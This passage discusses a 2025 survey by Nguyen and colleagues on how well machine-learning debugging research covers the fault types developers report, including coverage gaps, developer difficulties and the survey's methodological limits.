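Debugging research also covers some common problems much better than others. For their 2025 survey, Nguyen and colleagues screened 486 papers on debugging machine learning and kept 96. They matched these to the types of fault that Humbatova and colleagues had collected from developers:

| | Share that no paper in the survey addressed |
|---|---|
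| Types of fault | 46.9% |
| Faults in GitHub issues | 52.6% |
| Faults that developers mentioned in interviews | 70.3% |

The papers addressed 48% of the fault types. Researchers had also studied the remaining 5% or so, such as faults in trained weights, but these were missing from the original collection. Researchers had concentrated on network structure and on settings such as the learning rate. They had paid little or no attention to data processing and the misuse of library functions, which came up often in practice.

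Nguyen and colleagues also reanalysed the interviews and identified 13 kinds of difficulty. The most common included processing data from a specialised field, using frameworks with unclear error messages, and understanding how the model and its training work. For example, a tool that suggests a better learning rate would be little help to a developer whose program misreads a hospital's image format.

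These percentages probably overstate the gap. The survey searched selected conferences and journals for words such as "bug", "fault", "debug" and "repair", so it could easily have missed work on slices or wrong labels that uses other terms. It also excluded papers that didn't test their methods on real faults. Its categories are not entirely consistent, since mislabelled training data appear among both the faults that researchers have addressed and those they haven't. The evidence about developers' needs comes from interviews and GitHub issues that Humbatova and colleagues had collected by 2019, before most developers worked with large language models.

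Public bug reports such as GitHub issues underrepresent faults in the data, as the counts of wrong labels in the issues and interviews showed. Researchers who choose problems from these reports will therefore tend to neglect those faults.
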